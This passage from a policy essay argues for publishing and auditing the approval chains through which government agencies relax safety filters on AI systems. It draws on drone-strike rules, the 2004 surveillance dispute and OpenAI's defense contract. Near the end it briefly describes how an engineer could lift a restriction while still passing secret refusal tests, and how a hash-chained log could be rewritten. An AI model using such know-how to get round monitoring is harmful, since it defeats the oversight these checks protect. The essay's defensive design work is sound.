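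Three US presidents in a row kept their rules on drone strikes secret at first. In May 2013, President Barack Obama approved guidance on who could authorize strikes and capture raids against suspected terrorists outside war zones. His administration published a three-page fact sheet but kept the guidance classified until August 2016, when it released a redacted copy under a court order won by the ACLU, a civil liberties group. The next year President Trump replaced it with rules that the White House (2017) marked secret until the end of 2043, though a redacted text has since come out. President Biden approved stricter rules in October 2022 and had partly declassified them by the following July, according to Kokotakis (2023).

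Trump rescinded Biden's rules on January 30, 2025, and restored his own. Outsiders learned of the change from the press about a month later. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) relied on an unnamed defense official, and Air & Space Forces Magazine could not establish when the policy had taken effect. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), which covers changes made during 2025, gives the exact date.

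Congress required that report in the defense act for fiscal 2018, which told the president to report changes to the rules on using force. The White House (2022) notified Congress of Biden's rules under the same law, in an unclassified document, about a month after he approved them. A similar law for AI could require agencies to report each change to an approval chain, even if the relaxations themselves stay secret.

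### When lawyers change the limit

The hardest departure to detect occurs when an agency reinterprets a restriction instead of relaxing it. Suppose an agency has published that nobody may use its AI to profile people who are not under investigation. An agency lawyer then decides that a person is "under investigation" as soon as an analyst opens a preliminary file. Analysts can now profile almost anyone without anyone requesting or signing a relaxation. The list of settings does not change, the count of relaxations stays at zero, and an auditor who samples relaxations finds nothing to review.

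Something similar happened after the hospital dispute, when two of the lawyers who had rejected Yoo's reasoning finished a new opinion on the modified program in May 2004. Congress had authorized the president in 2001 to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. The lawyers read this phrase as covering signals intelligence, inside the United States as well as abroad. Their analysis was more careful than Yoo's, but the public still did not know that the government was interpreting the law this way.

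Such readings matter much more under an "any lawful use" clause. If a developer itself bans domestic surveillance, a government lawyer's new reading of a statute does not change that ban, and the developer can dispute any interpretation of its own wording. If the contract permits every lawful use, the law is the only limit, and the government's lawyers are usually the first to interpret it. On a classified system, their interpretation may also be the final one. The agency's general counsel then has as much influence over what the AI may do as any official who approves relaxations, but a published list of approvers would not include the general counsel.

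Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) points out that OpenAI's contract refers to Defense Department policies that the department could later change. Some key terms have no settled meaning. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to review its directive on such weapons every year, so the official definition could change with each review.

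The best evidence that publishing contract language helps comes from OpenAI's deal. The company published an extract in February, which let critics quickly point out kinds of surveillance that the wording might permit. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. OpenAI announced revised terms on March 2. It also said the department had affirmed that defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use the service without a separate agreement, according to Notebookcheck.

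Agencies could therefore publish their definitions of terms such as "investigation" and "surveillance", and log any changes. The yearly report on the use of force is a partial model because it has headings for legal interpretations as well as policies, but such a report can reveal little. For 2025, the White House wrote "No change" under the heading on the scope of the 2001 authorization. Later in the report, it disclosed that the military had been striking drug trafficking groups in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific since September, and justified the strikes in a few sentences about self-defense and the president's constitutional powers. Readers learn that officials considered the strikes lawful but not how they reached that view.

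A filter offers some protection here, because it keeps blocking the same requests after lawyers adopt a new legal interpretation. *Our agreement with the Department of War* claims that OpenAI can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, since it runs and updates the classifiers itself. If so, analysts relying on the new interpretation would have their requests blocked, and someone would still have to ask for a relaxation.

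### Objections to publishing the chain

Publishing the approver's title may invite pressure on whoever holds the office, because defense contractors would know whom to lobby and foreign intelligence services would know whom to target. But the strongest pressure in 2004 came from colleagues who already knew whose signature they needed, and a published rule helped Ashcroft resist it. A federal statute makes the deputy the acting attorney general when the attorney general is disabled, so Ashcroft could refuse from his hospital bed by pointing to his deputy, Comey, who held the power. Card later told Mueller that he and Gonzales had not known Comey was acting attorney general, which suggests that agencies should also tell their staff who currently holds each role.

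The 2013 strike guidance is probably the best test of whether publication helps adversaries. *Presidential Policy Guidance* (Siemion, 2017) reproduces and explains the redacted text. The CIA or the Defense Department could nominate a person for killing after its general counsel advised that the target was lawful. Deputies from several agencies reviewed the case. If the heads of those agencies all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the strike after notifying the president, and could not delegate that decision. If they disagreed, or if the target was a "U.S. person", the president decided.

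A militant who read the 2016 release learned which officials might discuss him, but that would not help him hide. He would have gained more from the rule that forces should normally strike only with "near certainty" of harming no noncombatants, because it gave him a reason to stay close to civilians. The administration disclosed that rule in the 2013 fact sheet but withheld most of the approval process for three more years. No public evidence appears to link the 2016 release to a failed operation, though officials might well keep such a failure secret.

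Commanders also worry about delay. The official who spoke to Air Force Times said military leaders thought the White House had been too involved in approving strikes, which slowed their response to targets who might soon move. Strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 required approval from seven decision makers, including the president, according to a leaked study that CBS News describes. The government hadn't published that process, so the delay came from the number of approvers. Publishing the rules would add little delay, as long as the agency does it once and doesn't announce each case in advance.

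Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone equipment tries to reduce delay by giving every approval step a named owner, a deadline and a route for escalation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if an approver does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Approvers can also grant interim permission when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. An AI approval chain could copy most of this. But the memo, as ExecutiveGov describes it, requires a signed explanation only for refusals, and officials deciding whether to loosen an AI filter should have to explain approvals too.

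Lawyers and technical staff may give less candid advice if they expect the public to read it. This is a good reason to keep their memos out of the public version, but a weaker reason to keep the chain itself secret, since a list of offices and deadlines contains no advice. Extreme secrecy can also make advice worse. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that relying on Yoo alone, without the usual review by colleagues, had contributed to a legal analysis that was at least factually flawed. Ashcroft later wrote that he had been certifying the program on a "misimpression" of some of its activities.

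The objection has more force against giving inspectors the drafts and written objections. The inspectors general could reconstruct the events of March 2004 largely because Mueller, Goldsmith (the head of the Justice Department's legal advice office) and others had kept notes. Officials who expect an inspector to read their notes within days may stop taking them. Giving inspectors signed decisions immediately but drafts later would reduce that risk.

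The strike rules best support the objection that publishing can falsely reassure people. The 2013 guidance did not apply in "areas of active hostilities", a phrase it left undefined. When the administration released the text in 2016, it counted only Syria, Iraq and Afghanistan as such areas, according to Human Rights First. Early in 2017, Trump added parts of Yemen and Somalia, at least temporarily. Anyone who had read the guidance but missed that decision would have thought its protections still covered people living there.

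AI approval chains are open to the same trick. An agency could publish a strict chain, then classify a whole activity as "combat support" that is exempt from it. Agencies should therefore publish the exemptions next to the rules and log every new one. Still, even a misleading text gave critics a baseline for judging later changes. In December 2017, Siemion reported that the planned replacement would drop the requirement that a target pose a continuing, imminent threat to US persons. Readers could recognize this as a loosening because the Obama administration had published the requirement, first in the 2013 fact sheet and then in the full text.

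### Making a published chain testable

Brown, the OpenAI researcher, also argued that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, according to TechRadar. To avoid relying on trust, outsiders need evidence that is beyond the control of the officials in the chain.

Such evidence starts with a log of every change to a system's settings, kept by someone other than the people who want the change. The developer can keep it if the system runs in the developer's cloud, but on an air-gapped network the agency has to, and an inspector needs some way to tell whether anyone has edited it. One common method adds to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that if someone alters or deletes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. That person could recalculate all the later codes, but an inspector who had saved the latest code each month would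 notice the difference. The software must also refuse to change a filter without writing an entry, or changes made as informal favors will go unrecorded.

Inspectors can check the system's behavior as well. Every month, they could send it the same few hundred requests that its current settings should block and count the refusals. If the system started compiling the movements of named people and the log showed no relaxation, somebody would have gone around the chain. The inspectors would have to keep the test requests secret, since an engineer who knew them could lift a restriction and still make the system refuse those requests. A monthly test could also miss a filter that was off for one weekend.

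Inspectors general can do this work only if the officials they are examining cannot keep them out. The Justice Department's ethics office tried to investigate the department's role in the surveillance program, but Bush personally refused to give its staff the necessary security clearances, according to The Spokesman-Review. The department's inspector general did eventually investigate, but Ashcroft declined an interview, and the unclassified joint report came out more than five years after the hospital visit. The government released a partially declassified version of the full report only after the New York Times sued, according to the inspector general's office (DOJ OIG).

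A statute could give inspectors automatic access to every relaxation file and require the agency to tell Congress if anyone withholds one. This safeguard would be weaker if a president could easily replace the inspectors. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

Some departures will be discovered only if an insider reports them. Comey and Mueller could threaten to resign and expect the president to care, but a contractor's engineer has no such leverage. US law lets intelligence employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees, but the term excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An engineer who complains about a loosened filter may seem merely to disagree with a policy if the approval rules are secret, but can report a specific violation if a published rule reserves that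 decision for the deputy administrator. Agency lawyers might still say that breaking an internal directive isn't serious enough to count as an urgent concern, so the law would need to name such violations. The developer's contract would also have to let its staff speak to inspectors general and to Congress.

Criminal penalties have a poor record in this area. FISA made it a crime for officials to conduct electronic surveillance without statutory authority, yet prosecutors charged nobody for running Bush's program, probably in part because officials could point to legal opinions that approved it. A consequence that doesn't depend on a prosecutor may work better. For example, an agency could lose the use of whatever an unauthorized relaxation produced, much as the NSA had to block access in 2004 to internet metadata it had collected.

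An analyst who expects inspectors to lock away any profile made under an unapproved setting has little reason to go around the chain. That deterrent fails if commanders use the profile for a strike before anyone checks, because nobody can undo the strike. The penalty would then have to fall on the official who ordered the change, through discipline or loss of authority. In NSPM-11, Trump threatens companies with the loss of their contracts if they repeatedly defy his policies, but he sets no penalty for an official who gets a system's restrictions relaxed through an unauthorized route.
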